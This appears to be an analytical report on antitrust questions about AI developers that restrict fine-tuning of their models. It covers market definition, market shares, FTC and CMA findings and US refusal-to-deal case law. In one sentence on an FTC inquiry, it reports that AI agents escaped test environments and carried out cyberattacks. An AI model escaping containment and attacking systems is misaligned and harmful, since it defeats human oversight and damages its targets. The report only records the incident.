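At a margin of 60%, a 10% price rise is profitable if the firm loses less than a seventh of its sales. Withdrawing fine-tuning makes a developer's product worse without changing its price, but US and EU guidelines let authorities apply the same test to a fall in quality.

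The test can mislead when a firm already has a monopoly. Such a firm has probably raised its price until customers began to leave, so a further 10% increase would drive many of them away, making the firm appear to face plenty of competition. Lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that cellophane competed with all other flexible wrapping. The risk is probably smaller in AI, where prices are falling fast. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month among business customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company.

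### All models, or only the best ones?

Nobody has published an experiment with the test's hypothetical price rise, which is lasting and covers many models at once. The closest estimate comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). They mainly used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same model, and the researchers compared day-to-day changes in those companies' prices. A host that raised its price by 1% lost slightly more than 1% of its volume.

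At a 60% margin, that host could raise its price by 10%, lose about 11% of its sales and still increase its profit, even though its customers could get the identical model elsewhere. Taken literally, this would make every host of every model a separate market, which is absurd. The estimate measures how customers react within days, whereas the test concerns a lasting price increase.

Another OpenRouter study, *State of AI* (2026), found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. But the study compared different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, so the result is weak evidence of how customers would respond if one model's price rose.

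Customers' choices are better evidence, and they suggest that many customers don't regard a cheaper model, or even another company's good one, as a close substitute. According to Demirer and colleagues, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models that do equally well on benchmarks, yet they account for less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Among Ramp's customers, Anthropic's and OpenAI's top model lines took 69.5% of spending in October 2026, slightly more than the month before. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) shows that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage moved over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious change for the rival models tracked for comparison.

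Whether frontier developers have market power depends heavily on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) told the US Justice Department in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that there is no single "AI market" and that some AI products may compete with products that involve no AI. They warned that defining a market too narrowly would make ordinary firms look powerful.

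A market limited to frontier models is therefore a plausible definition for coding tools but a poor one for translation. Authorities can define a market around one group of customers if the supplier can charge that group a different price. Doing so is difficult when the supplier publishes a price per token, but would be easy if it negotiated contracts for fine-tuning.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

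Open-weight models matter more for customization than for ordinary use, because a start-up that can't tune a closed model can tune an open-weight one instead. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that start-ups often do this.

Opponents of Chinese open-weight models have also provided evidence that the models are real substitutes. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.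 If Congress agreed, companies doing that work would have fewer alternatives, and a closed developer's refusal to let them fine-tune would hurt them more.

Susan Athey, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said that two or three open models of "high enough quality" could be enough to constrain the commercial ones. Manne and colleagues quote her in support. But a good open model could hold down the price of simple customer-service work without helping a coding start-up whose users want the best model available. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) calls open-source development only an imperfect substitute for other competition.

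### What is fine-tuning worth?

The narrowest of the three candidate markets is frontier models that customers can fine-tune. It passes the hypothetical monopolist test only if customers would pay 5 to 10% more to keep fine-tuning rather than write a better prompt for a stronger model. If most would write the prompt instead, a developer that refuses fine-tuning does them little harm.

Some evidence favours prompting over fine-tuning. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) adapted a small open-weight model, Qwen3 8B, to four tasks, including checking factual claims and answering questions that required several documents. They did this once by training the model with reinforcement learning on 24,000 attempts, and once by leaving the weights alone and having a language model read the failed attempts and rewrite the prompt. The rewritten prompts did 10% better on average and needed as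 few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. But both methods used the same small model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model with a good prompt would also beat a fine-tuned one.

The results that favour fine-tuning come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in it, such as OpenAI, which built a custom model for Harvey, and Cognition. Cognition's success with an open-weight model suggests that a company can get much of the value of fine-tuning without a closed developer's permission.

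The most useful test would compare a current frontier model fine-tuned for a task with the same model given a carefully written prompt. Outside researchers can't readily run this test because no developer publicly offers fine-tuning for its newest models. A customer that was denied fine-tuning would therefore have trouble proving what it had lost.

Cost is easier to work out. Suppose each request contains 1,600 tokens of standing instructions and 400 tokens of new text, the answer is 200 tokens long, and an output token costs six times as much as an input token. Suppose also that fine-tuning makes the instructions unnecessary, as it did for most of Indeed's prompt, but the tuned model costs 1.5 times as much to run, as Google's do. Many providers also cache text that a customer sends repeatedly and charge much less for it. The example assumes a 90% discount.

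| Method (illustrative) | Cost per request, in input-token units |
|---|---|
| Prompting, no caching | 2,000 + 1,200 = 3,200 |
| Fine-tuning | (400 + 1,200) × 1.5 = 2,400 |
| Prompting, with caching | 160 + 400 + 1,200 = 1,760 |

Fine-tuning saves a quarter of the cost without caching, but prompting is the cheapest of the three options with caching. The tuned model would then be cheapest only if its premium were below 10%. This fits OpenAI's explanation that prompting is now cheaper, so customers who still pay for fine-tuning on such terms probably care more about better answers than lower bills.

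Few customers seem to want fine-tuning very much. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 495 US decision-makers, found that prompt design was the most common way to customize a model, followed by retrieval. Fine-tuning was "still niche" and mostly the work of the most advanced teams. Wang and colleagues found that large companies had moved away from it. Refusing fine-tuning would therefore mainly harm a small group of specialist firms, including makers of coding tools.

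The market could be defined even more narrowly, as one developer's models. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the US Supreme Court accepted that parts and repairs for a single maker's machines could form a market if owners of the machines were locked in. A company with a fine-tuned model may be similarly locked in, since its adapter doesn't work on any other model. But it can reuse its training data elsewhere, and it can switch suppliers when the developer retires the base model, since it has to repeat the training then anyway.

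### Who has the largest share?

The most widely quoted market shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. For the 2025 survey, Tully and colleagues at the firm asked companies how much of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by company size and checked the results against published financial figures. The newest shares are in the firm's *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026).

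| Estimated share of business spending on model access | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |

(Ramzanali and Rajan give the size of this market as $37 billion in 2025, but that was Menlo's total for all business spending on generative AI. Model access accounted for $12.5 billion of it.)

Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, got a very different result. Wang and other partners at the firm surveyed 100 of the world's largest companies and reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had about 56% of their spending. Each investor found that a company it had invested in was in the lead, and both disclosed their stakes. The results differ at least partly because the Andreessen Horowitz survey left out start-ups, including the coding companies that buy a lot of Claude.

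Ramp's payment records are a more neutral source. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in its data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's merged company. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). These figures support Menlo's view that Anthropic leads, but they can't confirm the 55% because they count customers of any size and include subscriptions.

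Since only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, these figures also imply that at least half of the paying businesses bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a business with a second supplier may hardly use it. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models gave more than 90% of their work to one.

In the US, the traditional guide is Judge Learned Hand's statement in *Alcoa* (1945) that a 90% share is enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% is doubtful, and 33% is certainly not enough. Courts today usually look for roughly two thirds or more, and rarely find monopoly power below half. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *AKZO* (1991) that a 50% share is evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances, and the European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%. UK practice is similar.

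By Menlo's figures, Anthropic would be presumed dominant in the EU but would fall short of the usual US threshold. The same would be true of OpenAI by Andreessen Horowitz's figures. The result changes again if the market is measured by usage instead of spending. Menlo puts open-source models at 4% of spending but 19% of usage. If closed models all cost the same, Anthropic's share of usage would be about 46%, but it is probably lower because Claude has tended to be expensive.

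| Market | Leading developer's share | EU and UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foundation models, by spending | Anthropic, 55% | Dominance presumed | Probably too low |
| All foundation models, by usage | Anthropic, about 46% or less | Possible, not presumed | Very unlikely |
| The three leading developers' models, by spending | Anthropic, 58% | Dominance presumed | Probably too low |
| Closed models open to self-serve fine-tuning | Probably Google or Amazon; Anthropic has none | Unclear | Unclear |

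The third row is a rough stand-in for frontier models, since all three developers also sell cheaper ones. The last row gives a perverse result, because a company that refuses to offer fine-tuning has no share of the market for it, while the companies that do offer it look powerful. A court would instead have to ask who controls the models that customers want to tune. The Court of Justice allowed a similar approach in *IMS Health* (2004), when it accepted that an input could count as a market even if its owner had never sold it separately.

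High market shares are also weaker evidence of market power in a young industry. When the EU's General Court upheld the approval of Microsoft's purchase of Skype in 2013, it reasoned that large shares in a fast-growing sector with short innovation cycles may not last and don't necessarily indicate market power.

### What does rapid turnover mean?

OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years, which is unusual for a monopolist. Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that it is normal for leaders in digital markets to lose ground. Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm seemed unbeatable until the iPhone and Android replaced them. Barnett sees little basis for antitrust intervention in AI at this stage. Manne and colleagues add that Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI but could not stop ChatGPT from becoming the most successful chatbot.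 On this view, a leader that treats its customers badly will soon lose them to a competitor with a better model.

Ramzanali and Rajan describe the same turnover as a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for the few months after a major release. They think this could be worse for companies building on the models than an ordinary monopoly, because small leads compound quickly when technology changes fast. They also doubt that the turnover will continue if AI systems become better than people at improving AI. Narechania and Sitaraman argue instead that the technology changes quickly but a small group of companies stays in control of it.

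Barnett's examples are less reassuring for a start-up than for the economy as a whole, because a start-up can fail while it waits for a competitor to overtake its supplier. Nokia led the phone market for years before it fell, whereas Windsurf's troubles in 2025 lasted less than two months. Barnett also wrote mainly about investments and partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, and didn't directly address how developers treat the customers they compete with.

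The evidence also raises problems for the serial-monopoly argument. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually keeps that position for only a few months, and that none of the top ten models at the end of 2025 had existed ten months earlier. But much of this turnover comes from companies replacing their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that doesn't reduce Anthropic's market power. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. But in Menlo's estimates of business spending, the leading company has changed only once since 2023, and Anthropic's share has risen in every annual report.

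Most customers don't switch providers often, either. According to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), a survey of 150 technical leaders, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysis, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in 6 to 12 months, but that the difficulty of switching away from Claude Code doesn't fade similarly. Overall, the record looks more like Narechania and Sitaraman's small, stable group than like constant upheaval or a series of monopolies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of business usage in 2025 and 95% of spending in 2026. SpaceXAI may change this, since its share of paying businesses on Ramp grew by half in October alone.

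If Ramzanali and Rajan are right, ordinary competition law will be hard to apply. The European Commission normally treats about two years as long enough to show lasting power over prices, and US courts also require monopoly power to be durable. A developer that led for six months and excluded a rival in that time might never meet either standard.

Turnover also doesn't help a customer who wants to fine-tune a model if every new leader has the same policy. Competition could still help if a weaker developer offered fine-tuning to win customers from the leaders. Google may be doing this. Its share of spending fell by more than half in a year, and it is the only one of the three still expanding self-serve fine-tuning, while Anthropic, which has the largest share, has no public fine-tuning offer. But Google was already offering fine-tuning when its share was rising, so its recent decline in share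 can't be the whole explanation.

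## What have the FTC and the CMA found about foundation-model markets?

Competition authorities can order companies to hand over internal documents, so they can find out why a developer turned a customer away, which market shares don't reveal. The FTC and its British counterpart, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), have studied foundation-model markets since 2023. Both have warned that large companies could shut out smaller ones, and the FTC has published evidence about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. But their main documents contain little about who may fine-tune a model.

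### Three ways to get a fine-tuned model

In June 2023, FTC staff published a blog post, *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, that clearly describes what a company needs in order to fine-tune a model. The post has no legal force. Staff drew on general knowledge of the technology and of past cases, and did not accuse any AI developer of wrongdoing.

The staff pointed out that fine-tuning takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. With LoRA, a developer can do it on consumer-grade graphics chips. But fine-tuning requires an existing base model, so a company must partner with the owner of one, pay to develop its own, or use one that is publicly available.

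OpenAI used to accept any paying customer as a partner in this sense, but newcomers must now use other developers' tuning services or open models. The staff expected the quality of open models relative to private ones to be a key factor in how hard it would be to enter the market.

The staff also considered companies that sell products built on their own model while offering the model to others through an API. They saw a risk that such companies would offer access on "terms which exist to protect their incumbent position". This concern fits OpenAI and Anthropic in coding quite well, and it would cover a rule that stopped competitors from fine-tuning. But the staff gave no test for recognizing such a term. Requiring an expensive security audit may protect established firms even if the developer introduced the requirement purely for security. If a term's purpose is what matters, the FTC would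 probably need the developer's internal documents to prove that purpose.

In the post, the staff also warned about companies that attract customers and data with open-source products and later close those products to lock customers in and competitors out. The staff called this "open first, closed later".

### The CMA's market review

The CMA began a review of foundation models in May 2023. It proposed principles in a report that September and confirmed them, with changes, in April 2024. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the longer of two updates from that month, is based on public information and conversations with people in and around the industry. After the September report, officials met more than 30 interested parties, held a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, and spoke to about 20 more parties in 2024. The CMA quotes most comments anonymously, so readers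 often can't tell whether a remark came from a large company or a small one.

They described a lively market with more than 330 known models, over 120 of them released in roughly the previous six months. Before the September report, some firms had told the CMA that switching between models was relatively easy. When officials asked again, most said they had never switched, which is consistent with the low switching rates in Menlo's later survey.

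The CMA was still concerned about where the market was heading, and named three connected risks:

- Companies that control critical inputs for developing models may restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition.
- Powerful companies in consumer or business markets could use their position there to distort customers' choice of AI services.
- Partnerships between important companies could strengthen or extend the market power they already have.

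The CMA's warnings were mainly about Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, which were already strong in older digital markets. OpenAI and Anthropic appear mostly as their partners. By Menlo's 2026 estimates, however, those two developers now take 86% of business spending on model access. Those warnings therefore need some adjustment to fit a dispute in which Anthropic or OpenAI is the powerful supplier and a coding start-up is the customer.

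To illustrate the partnership risk, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships since 2019 linking those five companies or Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with firms that develop models, use them or supply tools for them. The CMA worked from public sources and included investments and any relationship that either company called a partnership or collaboration. An agreement to list a developer's models on a cloud platform could therefore count, and most of the deals did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. The count is good evidence that the industry is closely connected, but it doesn't show how many of the deals harm competition. The CMA accepted that partnerships can help developers obtain scarce inputs and reach customers faster.

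### Does a base model count as an input?

The CMA's first risk looks closest to the customization problem, but the inputs the CMA discusses are data, computing power, expertise and funding, not models.

The CMA's examples of new foundation models include Smaug-72B, which Abacus.AI made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-72B, and Orca-Math, which Microsoft made by fine-tuning a Mistral model. If fine-tuning can produce a new foundation model, then the base model is an input, and a developer that refuses permission to fine-tune it is restricting an input. The CMA did not draw this conclusion. Smaug and Orca-Math also both started from open models, so their makers didn't need a competitor to run the training for them.

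The CMA discusses fine-tuning services in one short paragraph. It notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer fine-tuning tools on their platforms, and that OpenAI and Mosaic, an AI training company, provide fine-tuning services. These may help customers who want a model adapted to their needs but lack the technical staff to develop one. The paragraph doesn't cover who is eligible or whether a provider might refuse a competitor.

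Elsewhere in the update, the CMA observed that an API gives customers limited flexibility and makes them reliant on an outside supplier, and concluded that different types of access point should not be "unnecessarily limited". A customer that can send prompts but can't fine-tune has lost some of that flexibility. The word "unnecessarily" leaves room for limits with a good reason, such as safety, though the CMA did not explain how it would judge such reasons.

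One party also told the officials that models might need less fine-tuning as they became able to accept longer prompts, because the information a customer needs would fit in the prompt. OpenAI later gave a similar explanation for its wind-down.

### Six principles and what they could require

In September 2023, the CMA proposed separate principles of choice and flexibility. It merged them in 2024, leaving six principles in total. These six are guidance that the CMA only urged firms to follow. It did not apply them to vetted fine-tuning, so the last column below is an interpretation.

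| Principle | What the CMA wants | Possible meaning for vetted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get the inputs they need without undue restriction | Relevant if a base model counts as an input |
| Diversity | A lasting range of models, open and closed, and of business models | Vetting does less harm while good open models remain available |
| Choice | Customers can decide how to use models, and can switch | Customers should have other ways to adapt a model |
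| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling | A developer should not use vetting to favour its own products |
| Transparency | Customers know a model's risks and limits | Little, since this concerns the model and not the admission rules |
| Accountability | Developers and users answer for what they control | Some checking of customers is reasonable |

Fair dealing and accountability could conflict. The CMA noted that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer has less control over the training data and knows less about how the customer will use the result. A developer that shares responsibility for the result understandably wants to know the customer. One developer also told the CMA that companies with closed models can build in several layers of protection and monitor for harm, whereas bad actors can fine-tune an open model for harmful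 uses on their own machines, where nobody can monitor them. The CMA itself thought that both open and closed models carry risks and need safeguards.

The CMA saw a risk to competition if government rules on AI became so burdensome that only larger firms could comply. A developer's private approval process can have the same effect.

The CMA also shared the FTC staff's worry about companies that release their models openly at first and restrict access later. It observed that Mistral had released its first models openly in 2023 but sold its newest ones under paid licences in 2024. Mistral has since released the weights of Medium 3.5, which shows that a company can reverse such a restriction.

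### The joint statement of July 2024

On July 23, 2024, the European Commission, the CMA, the US Justice Department and the FTC issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). The agencies named risks much like the CMA's: concentrated control of key inputs, large digital companies extending their power into AI, and partnerships that could neutralize competitors. They endorsed three principles: fair dealing, interoperability and choice. The statement presents no new evidence, and the agencies stressed that each would continue to make its own decisions under its own laws.

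The signatories didn't mention fine-tuning, but they promised to scrutinize closely any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy or security. They did not assume that such claims are false. Interoperability means that different companies' products can work together, and asking a supplier for it is a smaller request than asking it to retrain its model. Still, a developer that refuses fine-tuning on security grounds is making a similar claim and should expect similar questions.

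They also warned that companies could expose competitively sensitive information by training models on business customers' data. The same could happen with the examples that customers upload for fine-tuning.

### What the FTC learned from the cloud partnerships

The FTC's main study has stronger evidence. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions even when it has no specific enforcement case. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The companies supplied information until September, and FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) the following January.

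The staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to public reports, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The staff found that the cloud companies received significant equity and some rights to share revenue, and that the AI developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud services. Some agreements also gave the investor exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions.

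From these terms the staff drew three areas to watch.

**Inputs.** A cloud company that partners with an AI developer might limit the computing power it sells to other developers. Such partnerships could also make it harder for other firms to hire skilled engineers.

Spending commitments, exclusivity clauses and technical barriers can make it harder for a developer to change cloud companies or use several. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips but don't sell them, so developers can use those chips only through the cloud of the company that designed them. Software written for one type of chip may not work on another. Similarly, a customer whose fine-tuned model works only with one developer's base model can find it harder to switch developers.

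The partnerships give cloud companies sensitive information that others may lack, including development methods, the developer's finances, and figures on customer usage and revenue. The staff noted that the cloud companies may be able to use it to build products that compete with their partners'. This might also affect a start-up that fine-tunes a model, because data about its business could reach the cloud company that invested in the developer, as well as the developer itself. The seriousness of this depends on how detailed the data is. Total usage across all customers would reveal little, while usage by customer could show which products are doing well.

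These are warnings about what could happen. The staff said the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They also combined or anonymized information to protect trade secrets, and cautioned that a term described in the report might not apply to all three partnerships.

A more basic limitation for customization is that the study examined AI developers as customers of the cloud companies. The FTC's orders covered the partnership agreements, their practical effects and competitive impact, competition for inputs, and information the companies had given to other governments. They were not aimed at how OpenAI or Anthropic chose among their own customers. The staff described fine-tuning data as material for bringing a model closer to human preferences, for example by having people rank its answers. Developers mostly do this work before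 release, and none of the study's summary findings concerns a customer's right to do its own fine-tuning.

The study contains one piece of evidence that supports a refused customer's argument. The staff cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that this would rise towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Even if he overestimated, a start-up that was refused access could not realistically build its own frontier model.

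### From competition to consumer harm

The FTC released its staff report on January 17, 2025, three days before the agency's leadership changed. The report appeared at the very end of the Biden administration, along with statements by members of the incoming majority, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025). Andrew Ferguson, who became chair that month, agreed with the report in part and dissented in part, joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak. In August, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

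Holyoak (2025) set out her own views more fully in a June 2025 speech, *Antitrust and AI*. She called the field "a competition enthusiast's paradise" but expected the high cost of developing models to push it towards a few companies. She asked enforcers to watch for a strategy that economists call "open early/closed late", in which a company attracts software developers with cheap, generous access until they depend on its model, then restricts access or raises its fees once it is dominant.

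FTC staff gave this warning in 2023 under almost the same name, so at least one commissioner still held the concern after the change of administration. Holyoak also applied it directly to model access, whereas the staff had been discussing open-source products. She listed platforms where developers can share fine-tuned models among the signs of the current "open" phase, and she thought companies might support such things less if the market consolidated.

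Eleven months later, OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service. This resembles her prediction, but the reasons probably differ. In her account, a company closes because it has become dominant. OpenAI, however, had lost much of its market share since 2023, and smaller companies that were not dominant made the same decision. Anthropic doesn't fit her account either, because it gained its leading share without ever opening most of its models to fine-tuning.

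Holyoak disagreed with many advocates of new rules about how to address the risk. She described the FTC and the Justice Department as enforcers, not regulators, and opposed deciding in advance how many competitors the market should have or what they should charge. Under this approach, a start-up that was refused fine-tuning would depend on the FTC bringing a case after the harm had begun. These were Holyoak's personal views and didn't commit the FTC.

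The FTC's best-known AI inquiry since then is not about competition. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but a spokesperson declined to give the Associated Press further details. A senior official described an industry-wide inquiry into dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC had opened it over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported AI agents that escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

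The FTC enforces both consumer protection and competition law, so an FTC inquiry into whether AI systems endanger people need not cover whether a developer unfairly refused a rival. The press accounts describe no competition complaint. The inquiry could even lead to tighter control of fine-tuning, since a developer under investigation for unsafe systems has good reason to be careful about who alters them.

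The FTC staff recorded that by January 2025 the UK's CMA had closed its merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection and into Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The CMA has since gained new powers over the largest digital companies. A merger inquiry examines influence over a company and how that influence affects competition, so closing one doesn't settle how Anthropic may treat its customers.

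### Neither agency's study covers vetted-only fine-tuning

Neither the FTC nor the CMA examined a service that lets only approved customers fine-tune a model in any of these documents. This is largely because the CMA finished its update in April 2024 and the FTC stopped collecting companies' information that September, well before Microsoft offered GPT-5 fine-tuning by invitation. The agencies' silence therefore doesn't mean they consider vetting harmless, and their general warnings aren't evidence that any developer has abused it.

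The FTC could investigate this with the same kind of order it used for the cloud partnerships. It could ask Microsoft who applied to fine-tune GPT-5, which applicants it rejected and why, how long approval took, and whether the rejected firms competed with Microsoft or OpenAI. If small firms and competitors were rejected far more often than other applicants with similar security, that would be the first direct evidence supporting the concern about entrenchment.

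## When does US law require a firm to deal with its rivals?

US law almost never requires a firm to deal with its rivals. Even a monopolist may usually refuse to supply a competitor, including when it does so to reduce competition. Courts make a narrow exception when a firm ends a profitable arrangement with a rival, at a cost to itself, to exclude that rival. They are stricter with a firm that supplies customers only if they stay away from its competitors. A developer's legal risk therefore depends mostly on what it offered in the past and what conditions it attaches to access.

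### The right to choose customers

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the government prosecuted a soap maker for refusing to sell to shops that undercut its recommended prices. The Supreme Court sided with Colgate, holding that a private business may choose its customers freely as long as it has no "purpose to create or maintain a monopoly".

Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers firms that do have such a purpose, and makes it illegal to monopolize, or attempt to monopolize, any part of US trade. Having a monopoly is legal in itself, so a plaintiff must prove both that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. A claim of attempted monopolization requires less market power, but the plaintiff must show a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. On Menlo's figures, Anthropic's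 share is probably too low for a monopolization claim but might be enough for an attempted monopolization claim. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses.

### From Otter Tail to linkLine

The Supreme Court has occasionally found a refusal to deal illegal. Otter Tail Power sold electricity to hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of them decided to run their own local systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), the Court held that the company had illegally used its control of the lines to keep the towns as retail customers.

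*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985) concerned a ski resort where one company owned three mountains and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket to all four, which was popular with skiers and profitable for both companies. The larger company then ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands, because turning away full-price sales made little sense unless the aim was to weaken a competitor.

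The Court has interpreted that exception narrowly ever since. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), an AT&T customer complained that Verizon was poorly filling AT&T's orders for access to Verizon's local telephone network. Verizon had given rivals this access only because a 1996 statute required it to. These systems lay "deep within the bowels of Verizon", and Verizon had never sold them to the public. The Court found no antitrust violation and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. It also distinguished *Otter Tail*, because the company in that case already carried power for other customers.

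*Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) extended this reasoning to prices. Internet providers that bought wholesale access from AT&T complained that its wholesale prices were too high, and its retail prices too low, for them to compete. The Court held that a firm with no antitrust duty to sell wholesale has no duty to set a wholesale price that leaves its rivals a profit.

Suppose a developer sells its own coding tool for $15 per user per month and charges rival toolmakers $12 of that for the model. A rival that spends another $5 per user on running its tool would lose $2 per user by matching the developer's price. Under *linkLine*, the rival has no claim unless the developer's $15 price is below the developer's own costs and the developer could later recover its losses by raising prices. The same reasoning would probably protect a high price for fine-tuning.

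### Novell, Qualcomm and the problem of profitable exclusion

In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a federal appeals court considered what counts as a sacrifice of profit. Microsoft had given outside software companies early access to some features of Windows 95 and later withdrew it. One of those companies was Novell, which then owned the word processor WordPerfect. Bill Gates had written in an internal email that holding the features back would help Microsoft's own Office programs.

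Novell still lost. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that the firm as a whole must sacrifice short-term profit, and that its refusal to deal must be irrational except as a way to harm competition. Microsoft might have sold fewer copies of Windows, but it expected to gain more from Office right away, so it had made no overall sacrifice.

Under *Novell*, an integrated AI developer can, oddly, be safer from liability when its refusal does more damage to a rival. In the invented example of a rival coding tool with 100 users, cutting off all supply earned the developer $120 if 60 users left the rival and cost it $240 if only 30 did. Only the second refusal involves a sacrifice, so only the second could satisfy the test, although the first drives away twice as many of the rival's users. Judges accept this result because otherwise an integrated firm could face a lawsuit whenever it kept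 something useful for itself.

*FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020) made the exception harder to use against a policy that applies to all rivals. Qualcomm licensed its patents to phone makers but not to rival chipmakers. It had previously made some agreements with chipmakers, but changes in patent law made licensing phone makers much more lucrative. The appeals court reversed the FTC's trial victory, finding that Qualcomm had changed its licensing practice to earn more and that it treated all rival chipmakers alike.

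Some courts are less strict. In *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), another appeals court let a refusal-to-deal claim continue without requiring the plaintiff to disprove the defendant's business reasons at the outset. A start-up's chances could therefore depend partly on where it sues.

### Essential facilities

A refused customer might instead argue that the model is an "essential facility", something competitors must have and can't build. The usual statement of the doctrine comes from an appeals court in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), which required four things:

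1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said it had never recognized this doctrine and declined either to adopt or to reject it. It added that the doctrine has no role where a regulator can already order access. Jing, who worked on the FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships, has considered how both theories might apply to AI chips if Nvidia favoured the companies it invests in. She concludes that *Trinko* greatly narrowed both theories.

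For fine-tuning, the second element is the hardest to prove. A start-up can't build its own frontier model, but it may be able to tune an open-weight one, as Cognition did. Lower courts have generally asked whether a competitor can do without the facility, and a somewhat worse substitute may defeat the claim. The fourth element is easier to prove if the developer already runs fine-tuning for other customers. No US regulator has general power to order access to a model, so *Trinko*'s point about regulators wouldn't block the claim.

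### FTC v. Facebook

The closest precedent involves software interfaces. Facebook began inviting outside developers to build on its platform in 2007, and in 2010 it added APIs that connected Facebook to independent apps and websites. One API let users of a chess app, for example, find Facebook friends who also played. Another let websites install the Like button. By July 2012, people were sharing nearly a billion items a day with Facebook through these connections. The apps gained users, and Facebook collected data on what people did elsewhere.

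In 2013, Facebook told developers not to use its platform to promote, or export data to, any product that replicated one of its core products. It cut off Path, a small social network, and Circle, a local one. According to the FTC, Circle had been gaining 600,000 to 800,000 users a day before it lost access and gained almost none afterward. Vine, Twitter's video app, lost access within hours of its launch. Facebook dropped the restriction in December 2018, and the FTC sued two years later. In its amended complaint, the FTC wrote that Facebook had "pulled the rug out from under firms perceived as competitive threats". Facebook's conduct was much like the "open early/closed late" strategy that Holyoak later warned about in AI.

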